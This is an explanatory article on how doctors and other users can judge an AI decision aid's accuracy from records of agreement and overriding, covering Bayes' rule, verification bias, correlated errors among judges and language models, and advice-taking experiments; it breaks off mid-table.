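# How people judge an AI decision aid from long records of agreement and overriding

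## The user, the machine and the record they leave

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a decision to a user, who then makes the final decision. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, list bail hearings, medical imaging and forensic face recognition among the settings where people work with one. Users often never learn whether a given recommendation was right. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot find out whether that defendant would have fled. Over months of work, though, user and machine leave a record of the cases in which they agreed, the cases in which the user overrode the machine, and any results that came to light. People judge the machine from this record, and the same record can come about in several ways.

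*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, is a mathematical study of whether a person who supervises a machine can find out which of them judges better. It uses a decision like a doctor's choice of whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample that a laboratory tests for cancer, from a patient with a suspicious finding. A machine reads the patient's scan and recommends "biopsy" or "no biopsy". Because the biopsy is also the test, there is no laboratory result for a patient the doctor sends home.

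### Ten patients

| Patient | Doctor's first judgment | Machine's recommendation | Final decision | Initial agreement | Final agreement or override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | biopsy | biopsy | biopsy | yes | agreement |
| 2 | no biopsy | no biopsy | no biopsy | yes | agreement |
| 3 | no biopsy | biopsy | biopsy | no | agreement |
| 4 | no biopsy | no biopsy | no biopsy | yes | agreement |
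| 5 | biopsy | no biopsy | biopsy | no | override |
| 6 | no biopsy | no biopsy | no biopsy | yes | agreement |
| 7 | no biopsy | biopsy | biopsy | no | agreement |
| 8 | biopsy | biopsy | no biopsy | yes | override |
| 9 | biopsy | no biopsy | no biopsy | no | agreement |
| 10 | no biopsy | no biopsy | no biopsy | yes | agreement |

Initial agreement means that the machine's recommendation matches the judgment the user formed before seeing it, as it does for six of the ten patients. Final agreement means that the user's final decision matches the recommendation, whatever the user first thought, as it does for eight. The other two are overrides, where the user finally decides against the recommendation. The final agreement rate and the override rate always add up to 100%, but the initial agreement rate can be higher or lower than the final one. One colleague could therefore report 60% agreement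 for these patients and another 80%, and both would be correct.

The doctor deferred to the machine on patients 3, 7 and 9, giving up her own differing judgment for the machine's. In the other five cases that ended in agreement, the machine did not change her judgment. With patient 8, the doctor and the machine both favoured a biopsy, but she then found an old scan on which the spot looked the same, so she left it alone. A record of overrides would list both patient 5 and patient 8, although only patient 5's case began with a disagreement.

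Most workplaces don't record what the user thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. Tejeda and colleagues point out that real applications usually display the recommendation together with the case, because this simplifies the work and saves time. When the user agrees with the AI, she may have changed her mind or may have held the same view all along. To estimate how often people change their minds, the researchers had participants classify blurred pictures in alternating blocks, with and without AI advice. They used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's skill and each picture's difficulty, and from those how often people had probably switched to the AI's answer. The estimates were close to the switching rates in a companion experiment where participants answered before seeing the advice. However, the method needs unaided answers to the same pictures, which few clinics would have.

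### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the user's belief about how good the machine's recommendations are, and reliance means following them. Definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. Intentions and circumstances affect whether the attitude leads to the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find it more trouble than it is worth.

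Suppose the doctor thinks the machine flags far too many harmless spots. She still follows every "biopsy" recommendation, because if she sent home a patient who later proved to have cancer, a lawyer would ask why she had ignored the warning. She relies on the machine completely but has little trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly doubted AI's mathematics but used it anyway, in one case because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Fear of a lawsuit and a lack of alternatives can both keep people following advice they think is poor.

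Now suppose she considers the machine a better reader of scans than she is. It recommends a biopsy because of a shadow, but she overrides it because she knows that surgery last month left a scar there. The machine never received the surgeon's notes. Relevant facts that the user has and the machine lacks are called private information, and overriding the machine because of them doesn't imply a low opinion of it. A manager who judged trust by counting overrides would wrongly conclude that this doctor distrusts the machine and that the one who fears lawyers trusts it.

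Psychologists and engineers studied how people trust and rely on automation well before present-day AI. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, identifies Muir's 1987 study as the first centred on trust in automation. It proposed a model for calibrating users' reliance on decision aids. Muir treated trust as a set of expectations, including technically competent performance, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Lee and Moray then modelled how operators' trust changes over time and how they choose between manual and automatic control, based on their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own skill. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which used a simulated pasteurization plant, Lee (1992) found that these two ratings, together with each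 operator's individual bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three controllers. *Understanding Is Key* reports that participants in the pasteurization studies also turned to unreliable automation during faults they could not manage by hand. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that trust develops from faith to dependability and then to predictability, but when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, they did not find faith to be the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's 2004 review organized the field's findings around calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.

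### The usual measures

Two measures of reliance dominate the experiments. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) defines them as follows:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the machine's recommendation ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions in which the user switched to the machine's recommendation ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

For the ten patients, the agreement fraction is 8/10, or 0.80, and the switch fraction is 3/4, or 0.75. The gap can be much larger. A user who initially agrees with the machine in 90% of cases and never changes her mind has an agreement fraction of 0.90 and a switch fraction of zero. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call switching the stricter measure of trust because it leaves out the cases in which user and machine agreed from the start. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026),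 an experiment with several AI advisers, participants who received diverging advice had average agreement fractions of 0.73, 0.70 and 0.67 on three tasks, and switch fractions of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.35. Switching fell by about a third from the first task to the second, while agreement hardly changed.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found each of these measures in eight. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. The switch fraction is 0.75 whether the doctor's three switches corrected three mistakes or spoiled three sound judgments. Experimenters who know the right answers can also count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), but a clinic that doesn't know them can't.

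Researchers also ask people how much they trust the machine, using either a single question or a longer instrument such as the Trust in Automation questionnaire or the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire and found only a weak correlation between the answers and reliance. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, followed people through repeated sessions and found that trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time, so one questionnaire at the end of a study can miss much of that change.

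### What a known result should do to a belief

A machine like the doctor's can miss a condition that is present or flag one that is absent, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the machine flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it doesn't flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition.

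Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them have cancer, a base rate of 10%. A machine with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 90 of the patients with cancer and 180 of the 900 without it, so one in three flagged patients has cancer. In a second clinic with 1,000 patients and a base rate of 1%, the same machine would flag 9 patients with cancer and 198 without, so only about one in 23 flagged patients would have cancer. A doctor who judged the machine by the share of biopsies that came back positive would wrongly think it far worse in the second clinic.

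Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say the doctor is sure that the machine is either good, with a sensitivity of 90%, or poor, with a sensitivity of 60%, and thinks both equally likely, so her odds on "good" are 1. She would have taken a biopsy from patient 1 whatever the machine recommended. The machine recommends it too, and the laboratory finds cancer. A good machine would recommend a biopsy for such a patient with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1.5, or a probability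 of 60%.

Suppose patient 5 also turns out to have cancer, but this time the machine recommended no biopsy and she took one anyway. A good machine misses such a patient with probability 0.1 and a poor one with probability 0.4, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25. The odds that the machine is good fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and the probability falls to about 27%. With these numbers, one miss lowers the odds by a larger factor than three correct flags raise them.

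The calculation assumes independent errors, meaning that, given the true answer, a mistake by one party doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If the cancers that the doctor spots are also the easy ones for the machine, its success with patient 1 counts for less. De Véricourt and Gurkan write the user's belief *b* as log-odds, log(*b*/(1−*b*)), which turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the correct flag adds 0.41 and the miss subtracts 1.39. Certainty in either direction corresponds to plus or minus infinity. Real users may not revise their beliefs like this, or at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) studies separately whether people's reported beliefs change after new evidence and, if so, how.

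### Which results come to light

Applying Bayes' rule requires results. Outcome feedback is later information on whether a recommendation or decision was correct. Users receive it for every outcome, for only some outcomes, as an overall accuracy figure, or not at all.

Experimenters can easily reveal every outcome, since they choose cases whose answers they already know. In the clinic, learning every outcome would take a biopsy of every patient, or years of follow-up.

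The doctor normally learns outcomes only for the patients she sends for a biopsy, here patients 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their laboratory results test three of the machine's four "biopsy" recommendations but only one of its six "no biopsy" recommendations, and that one only because she overrode it. This is selective verification, in which the decision taken determines which outcomes become known. De Véricourt and Gurkan, like much of the literature, call it verification bias.

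The manufacturer might supply an overall accuracy figure. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with help from an AI adviser of low, medium or high quality. Participants who received no accuracy figure switched to the adviser's answer about equally often regardless of its quality. Disclosing the quality reduced reliance on the low- and medium-quality advisers and did not change reliance on the high-quality one, which suggests that participants assumed the adviser was good unless told otherwise.

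Users who get no feedback can judge the aid only by whether it agrees with them. Spillner and colleagues gave their participants no feedback during fifteen cases, so that outcomes would not affect their trust, and told them only at the end how many of their own decisions had been correct.

### Who reads the record

The doctor knows things that no log contains, such as what she first thought and why she overrode the machine. But she sees only her own patients, and she remembers them selectively. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article in the trade publication AuntMinnieEurope, advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the tool, and says that after a year the notes will describe where it fails in their own department. Without outcomes, the notes show only where the radiologist and the tool disagreed, and either could have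 been wrong.

A doctor's employer can compare override rates across many doctors. Its log typically pairs each recommendation with the final decision but omits the doctor's first judgment and reasons. A doctor who accepts a recommendation because she fears a lawsuit therefore leaves the same entry as one who accepts it because she is convinced it is right.

An outside evaluator may have laboratory results from many hospitals and still lack the ones needed to judge the AI. Autier, in *AI for reading screening mammograms*, argues that studies of AI in breast screening overestimate its ability to detect cancer, because no biopsy results exist for women whose mammograms the AI flagged and the radiologists cleared. The same kind of result is missing for Patient 8, because the doctor decided against the biopsy that the machine recommended.

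## What agreement can show when the right answer is unknown

A doctor without laboratory results can compare the machine's recommendations with her own first judgments. If they often match, she may conclude that the machine is good. This conclusion is sound if she judges better than chance, if her errors and the machine's are independent, and if the cases on record are typical of her work. Under those conditions, the more accurate of two machines will agree with her more often in the long run.

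Agreement gives a separate check on a recommendation only if a doctor made the same judgment before seeing it. If she changes her judgment to match the recommendation, the agreement is an effect of the recommendation.

### The agreement formula

Suppose every case has two possible answers. Let *h* be the share of cases that the user judges correctly and *m* the share that the machine judges correctly. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, both are right in a share *hm* of the cases and both are wrong in a share (1−*h*)(1−*m*), so

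agreement = *hm* + (1−*h*)(1−*m*)

If a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a machine in 90%, with two possible answers per case and independent errors, both will be right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they will agree in 74%. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use this calculation for a person and an adviser. They point out that someone who treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate that accuracy, unless that person is always right. Here the doctor would estimate the machine's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%.

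If she knows her own accuracy, she can solve the formula for the machine's:

*m* = (agreement + *h* − 1) ÷ (2*h* − 1)

With *h* = 0.8 and agreement of 0.74, this gives 0.54/0.6, or 0.9. The estimate depends on which agreement rate she uses. Her initial agreement rate for the ten patients was 60%, which would put the machine's accuracy at 67%. Her final rate was 80%, which would put it at 100%, but only because she had chosen to defer to the machine in some cases.

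Ten patients are far too few for an estimate. Over 100 cases, chance alone can easily move an agreement rate of 74% by 9 percentage points either way, and dividing by 0.6 makes that about 14 points in the estimate of *m*. Over 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks to between 4 and 5 points. But a longer record doesn't correct a mistake about *h*, so a doctor who overrates her own accuracy will underrate the machine's. An agreement rate of 74% implies a machine accuracy of 98% if the doctor's true accuracy is 75% rather than 80%, but only 84% if hers is 85%.

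The closer her accuracy is to one half, the less she can learn. At *h* = 0.5, the formula gives an agreement rate of 50% for every value of *m*. A doctor who guesses will match half the recommendations of a perfect machine and half those of a useless one. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derive the general rule for comparing two people with a third. Applied to two machines with accuracies *m*₁ and *m*₂, it gives

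difference in agreement = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)(2*h* − 1)

If one aid is 10 percentage points more accurate than another, it agrees with the user 6 points more often when she is right 80% of the time, but only 2 points more often when she is right 60% of the time. If she is wrong more often than right, the more accurate aid agrees with her less often.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using four sets of human judgments with known answers. They compared each person's average agreement with everyone else in the group to that person's accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 among 40 dermatologists judging pictures of skin lesions, and 0.84 both among 90 political forecasters and among 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. Average accuracy in each group was well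 above chance, and decisions within each group were moderately correlated, so the pattern held even though the decisions were not fully independent.

High agreement went with high accuracy on what the researchers call "kind" cases, which most people judge correctly, but not on "wicked" cases, which most people get wrong. If a doctor's record contains many deceptive scans, the less accurate of two machines could agree with her more often.

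### Shared mistakes

The machine's accuracy depends on something that the agreement rate leaves out. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses a relation that holds whether or not the errors are independent. For two options it reads:

machine's accuracy = agreement rate + user's error rate − 2 × share of cases in which both are wrong

The machine is right in every case of agreement except the shared mistakes. It is also right in every case that the user got wrong, again except the shared mistakes, so they have to come off twice. For the doctor who is right 80% of the time and agrees with the machine 74% of the time, the machine's accuracy is 94% minus twice the share of shared mistakes. Many different machines would fit her record:

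| Cases in which both are wrong | Machine's accuracy | Correlation between their errors | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | −0.13 | 100% |
| 2% | 90% | 0 | 97% |
| 12% | 70% | 0.33 | 84% |
| 20% | 54% | 0.54 | 73% |

If the machine's errors are independent of the doctor's, the row with 90% is the correct one. In the bottom row, the machine repeats every mistake the doctor makes and adds many of its own. The doctor sees 74% agreement in all four cases, so she cannot tell which machine she has without knowing the outcomes.

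Shared mistakes can also give a less accurate machine a higher agreement rate than a more accurate one. A machine that is right only 70% of the time but repeats three quarters of the doctor's mistakes will agree with her in 80% of cases. The independent machine, which is right 90% of the time, will agree with her in 74%.

When errors are independent and the user is better than chance, the formula cannot produce an agreement rate above *h*, the user's accuracy, because even a perfect machine disagrees with the user whenever she is wrong. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the machine agrees with her in 84%. Both can be right in at most 80%, so both must be wrong in at least 4%. Solving the formula for *m* would give an impossible accuracy of 107%. This suggests shared mistakes or copying. She may have seen the recommendations before she made up her mind, or the developers may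 have trained the machine to reproduce doctors' decisions.

Errors can be correlated without any copying. Suppose half the scans are easy, and doctor and machine always read them correctly, while the other half are hard, and each reads them correctly only 60% of the time. Each is then right 80% of the time overall. Their errors on the hard scans are independent, yet over all scans they agree 76% of the time instead of the 68% that the formula gives. A doctor who applied the formula would estimate the machine's accuracy at 93% instead of 80%.

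Rare conditions cause a similar error. If 10% of patients have cancer, a doctor and a machine that both send everyone home are each right 90% of the time and agree 100% of the time, though neither ever finds a cancer. Their errors are still independent given the true answer, but when the formula uses overall accuracies, it also requires at least one of the two to be equally accurate on patients with and without the condition.

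### Updating on a single case

An agreement rate gives all the doctor's judgments equal weight, even though she is surer of some than others. Bayes' rule lets her account for how sure she is of each one and revise her beliefs about the patient and the machine together.

Suppose she is 90% sure that a patient needs a biopsy, and that she is right nine times out of ten when she is this sure. She thinks the machine is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to give random answers. An accurate machine would recommend the biopsy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is the agreement formula with her confidence in this case in place of *h*. A random machine would recommend it with probability 0.5. If the machine recommends the biopsy, the likelihood ratio in favour of "accurate" is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, and the probability that the machine is accurate rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If it recommends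 no biopsy, the ratio is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, and the probability falls to 0.26.

Her belief about the patient changes too. She expects the machine to be right 70% of the time, halfway between 90% and 50%. A "biopsy" recommendation therefore multiplies her odds that the patient needs one by 0.7/0.3, and a "no biopsy" recommendation divides them by the same number.

| Her confidence in "biopsy" | Chance machine is accurate, after agreement | The same, after disagreement | Her confidence after agreement | The same, after disagreement |
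|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 70% | 57% | 40% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% | 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 64% | 18% | 99.6% | 98% |

A clinician who is split 50–50 about a patient has no opinion for the machine to agree or disagree with. Its recommendation moves her belief about the patient to 70% in the direction of the advice, but doesn't change her trust in the machine. If she is already 99% sure, she can use her own judgment to check the machine, almost as she would use a laboratory result. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their confidence in roughly this way when they receive no feedback.

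Agreement is generally better evidence that an answer is right than that the judge who gave it is competent, since a poor judge can be right by luck. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups of independent and unbiased judges with many different mixes of competence. Answers that more judges gave were always much more likely to be right. The judges who gave those answers also tended to be more competent, but this relation ranged from very weak to very strong, and it was stronger when competence varied more within the population. Someone who believes all the AI decision aids on the market are about equally good should therefore learn little about how good any one of them is from its agreement with her.

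Small changes in the odds compound over a long record. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure of each of 100 judgments and the machine agrees with 74 of them. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the machine is 90% accurate, rather than 50%, by 0.74/0.5, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.26/0.5. If the odds start even, they end at about 160,000 to 1. But a machine with 70% accuracy that shared enough of her mistakes would produce the same 74 agreements, and she would be just as convinced that it was 90% accurate.

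### Models of source reliability

Philosophers study this problem in testimony, where a person hears a claim from a source of unknown quality and has to decide how far to believe the claim and how far to trust the source. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare two ways to judge a source. In outcome-based updating, the person checks the source's past reports against what happened. In expectation-based updating, the person checks them against what he or she already believes, as the doctor does when she has no laboratory results.

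Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model of expectation-based updating in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one reports "yes" with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. If *c* is the user's confidence in "yes" and *r* is her probability that the source is reliable, then after a "yes" report

new *r* = *cr* ÷ (*cr* + *a*(1−*r*))

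A machine's agreement should raise a doctor's trust in it only if a reliable machine would be more likely than an unreliable one to give the same answer. Suppose an unreliable machine would recommend a biopsy for 80% of patients, whatever their condition. A doctor is 70% sure that her patient needs a biopsy and thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine is reliable. If the machine recommends the biopsy, the probability that it is reliable should fall slightly, to 47%, even though they agree, because by her estimate a reliable machine had only a 70% chance of recommending it.

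The model also covers several sources. Suppose a doctor gives a surprising diagnosis a 10% chance, thinks each of several independent sources is 50% likely to be reliable, and sets *a* at 0.5. After one source reports the diagnosis, the probability that this source is reliable drops to 17%. If more sources report it too, the probability that each is reliable rises to 33% with two reports, 50% with three and 60% with four. By the fourth report, the probability of the diagnosis has risen to 90%. Unreliable sources would agree only by chance, which becomes a less plausible explanation as the reports accumulate. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on people, using sources that were independent or that shared a background, and found support for it.

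Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model replaces the two kinds of source with a continuous scale of accuracy, from always wrong to always right. The user assigns probabilities across this scale and updates them after each report. Suppose she thinks higher accuracies are more probable than lower ones and expects an average accuracy of 67%. If she is 90% sure that the right answer is "yes", a "yes" from the machine raises that average to 74% and a "no" lowers it to 55%. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, this model allows for a source that is wrong more often than chance.

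A user who allows for the possibility that a source is usually wrong may still fail to recognize one. In their simulations, Hahn and colleagues gave each simulated person ten reports from one source about one claim. People who began undecided and revised their trust as the reports came in ended up about as accurate as people who always assumed that the source was right two thirds of the time. If the source was usually wrong, mild initial trust led them to believe its first false reports, and the later ones then seemed to confirm that it was reliable. The results were better when the simulated people knew the base rate of the claim. If the base rate was close to 0 or 100%, their trust moved close to the source's true accuracy, but by then they were so sure of the answer that they gave the reports hardly any weight. Merdes (2018) writes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published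 code for the simulations, that the strategy fails systematically under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess about the source's accuracy if the person's background knowledge is accurate enough.

The doctor has one advantage over these simulated people, who heard ten reports on the same question. She sees a new patient each time and forms a fresh judgment from the scan, which adds information that did not come from the machine.

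### Is the reasoning circular?

The doctor uses her own opinion to decide that the machine is good, and then uses the machine to support that opinion, which a critic could call circular. In the example with 90% confidence, a single recommendation raises both her trust in the machine and her confidence about the patient.

Bayes' rule gives a partial defence of the doctor's reasoning, because the changes in her confidence and in her trust in the machine both follow from counting the recommendation once. She would go wrong if she then used her raised trust to count the same recommendation again, which would push her confidence from 95% to 98% without any new information. The procedure also doesn't favour the machine. Before she sees the recommendation, she expects agreement with probability 0.66 and disagreement with probability 0.34. Her trust would be 0.62 after agreement and 0.26 after disagreement,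 and the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.50, where she started. Her reasoning would be circular if she assumed that every recommendation was true and then gave the machine credit for being right, because her trust could then only increase.

The defence assumes that the doctor's confidence is justified, and agreement with the machine can't establish that. She needs separate evidence of her skill, such as earlier cases with laboratory results. Without it, she may end up trusting machines that make the same mistakes she does. A colleague who is 90% sure that the same patient does *not* need a biopsy would lower his trust in the machine to 26% after seeing the recommendation that raised hers to 62%, and both would have followed Bayes' rule. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that people who update this way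 can also move further apart in their beliefs because they began with different views of how reliable their sources were.

The charge of circularity is therefore logically mistaken, but it is still a useful warning in practice, because the doctor's conclusions about the machine can be no better than her knowledge of herself. Bringing in another judge is one way to reduce that dependence.

### Estimating accuracy from three judges

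With one doctor and one machine, there is a single agreement rate and there are two unknown accuracies. A third judge, say a second radiologist, brings the number of agreement rates to three and the number of unknown accuracies also to three. If all errors are independent, the agreement formula can be rewritten for any pair of judges as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1)(2 × second accuracy − 1)

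Suppose doctor and machine agree in 74% of cases, doctor and radiologist in 62%, and machine and radiologist in 66%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32. Multiplying the two results that involve the machine and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is twice the machine's accuracy minus 1, so the machine's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for the doctor and 70% for the radiologist. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers or any judge's accuracy in advance. But it does require assuming that the judges are mostly better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same three agreement rates.

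The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It avoids the trouble with rare conditions by estimating the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the steps. The analyst first assigns a provisional probability to each possible answer in every case, for instance from a majority vote, then treats these probabilities as correct to estimate how often each judge errs. Next, the analyst re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. With two options and three judges, the method has seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of answers provide seven independent pieces of data.

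*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that simpler calculations also approach the true accuracies as the number of cases grows, again if errors are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints between questions. For example, if one thing cannot belong to two categories, a classifier that assigns it to both must have made a mistake. On four data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

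A clinic with only one doctor and one machine can use the Hui–Walter method from epidemiology, which uses several populations in place of extra judges. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts the method to streams of data. If the same doctor and machine work in two clinics with different base rates, there are six unknowns and six independent frequencies. The method requires that each judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both clinics and, again, that the judges' errors be independent.

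None of these methods works as intended if some judges share mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and consults two similar machines, each right in 70%. Her errors are independent of theirs, so she agrees with each machine 62% of the time. The machines agree with each other 90% of the time, mostly because they make the same mistakes. The three-judge calculation would put each machine's accuracy at 95% and the doctor's at 63%, ranking the most accurate judge last.

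Adding the correlations between judges to the calculation doesn't solve this, because each pair of judges adds another unknown. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) stresses that two judges' error rates do not determine the correlation between them. Three judges therefore have six unknowns (three error rates and three correlations) but only three agreement rates.

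### How often AI models share mistakes

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, usually on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with one third if the models had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even ones with different makers and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

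Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark other models' answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched the marker's own. This method overrated models weaker than the marker, because it counted the mistakes they shared with the marker as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it counted their right answers as wrong when the marker had got the question wrong. A doctor who judges a decision aid by how often it agrees with her can likewise overrate an aid that is less accurate than she is and underrate one that is more accurate.

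Correlation reduces the value of a panel much faster than its size suggests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k*−1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another task. "Wrong" here means at odds with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous.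 But the correlation was just as high on a different test with definite answers.

When evaluators' biases are more highly correlated, adding evaluators removes almost no bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Random noise still averages out, so the panel's verdicts become steadier but stay almost as biased as a single member's. Running one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers by the same model to the same question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

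Choosing models from different makers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, then

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

In one comparison, based on readings of the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in the different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong individually, so pairing a model with a less accurate partner can cancel out the benefit of lower correlation.

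These figures all describe pairs of AI models, and a human user may be a more independent check. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent judges as the panels of models. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Someone who consulted all three would have seen strong agreement on diagnoses that people often disagreed with.

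*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an error common to all judges cannot be identified from their scores alone. Identifying it requires an outside reference, such as known answers, or further assumptions. Logical contradictions can still reveal some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and two models that accept both have made the same one. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared mistakes without an answer key. The count misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

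## Whether people treat agreement as a sign of quality

A user who knows how accurate she is, and who doesn't make the same mistakes as the machine, can learn something about its accuracy from how often it agrees with her. In experiments, people who aren't told the right answers often judge advisers this way, even where agreement is a poor guide. The effect is modest, though, and in one large experiment it disappeared from people's behaviour once they saw an accuracy figure.

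### Human advisers

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with simulated human advisers. Two boxes of dots appeared on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and participants reported which box held more dots and how sure they were. They then heard a recorded voice give an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer and their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant answered correctly about 71% of the time. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

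Each participant heard from four advisers over 500 rounds, two who were right 80% of the time and two who were right 60% of the time. Participants moved their answers further towards the advice of the more accurate advisers, and this was also true among the 23 people who received no feedback. Trust ratings in that group were also higher for the more accurate advisers, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Feedback made no reliable difference overall, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed one.

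In this experiment the advisers' errors were independent of the participants', so agreement was a fair guide to accuracy. A second experiment, also with 46 participants, broke that link by setting accuracy and agreement separately. In every ten rounds with an adviser, a typical participant was right seven times and wrong three times:

| Adviser | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
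|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeable | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeable | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreeable | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
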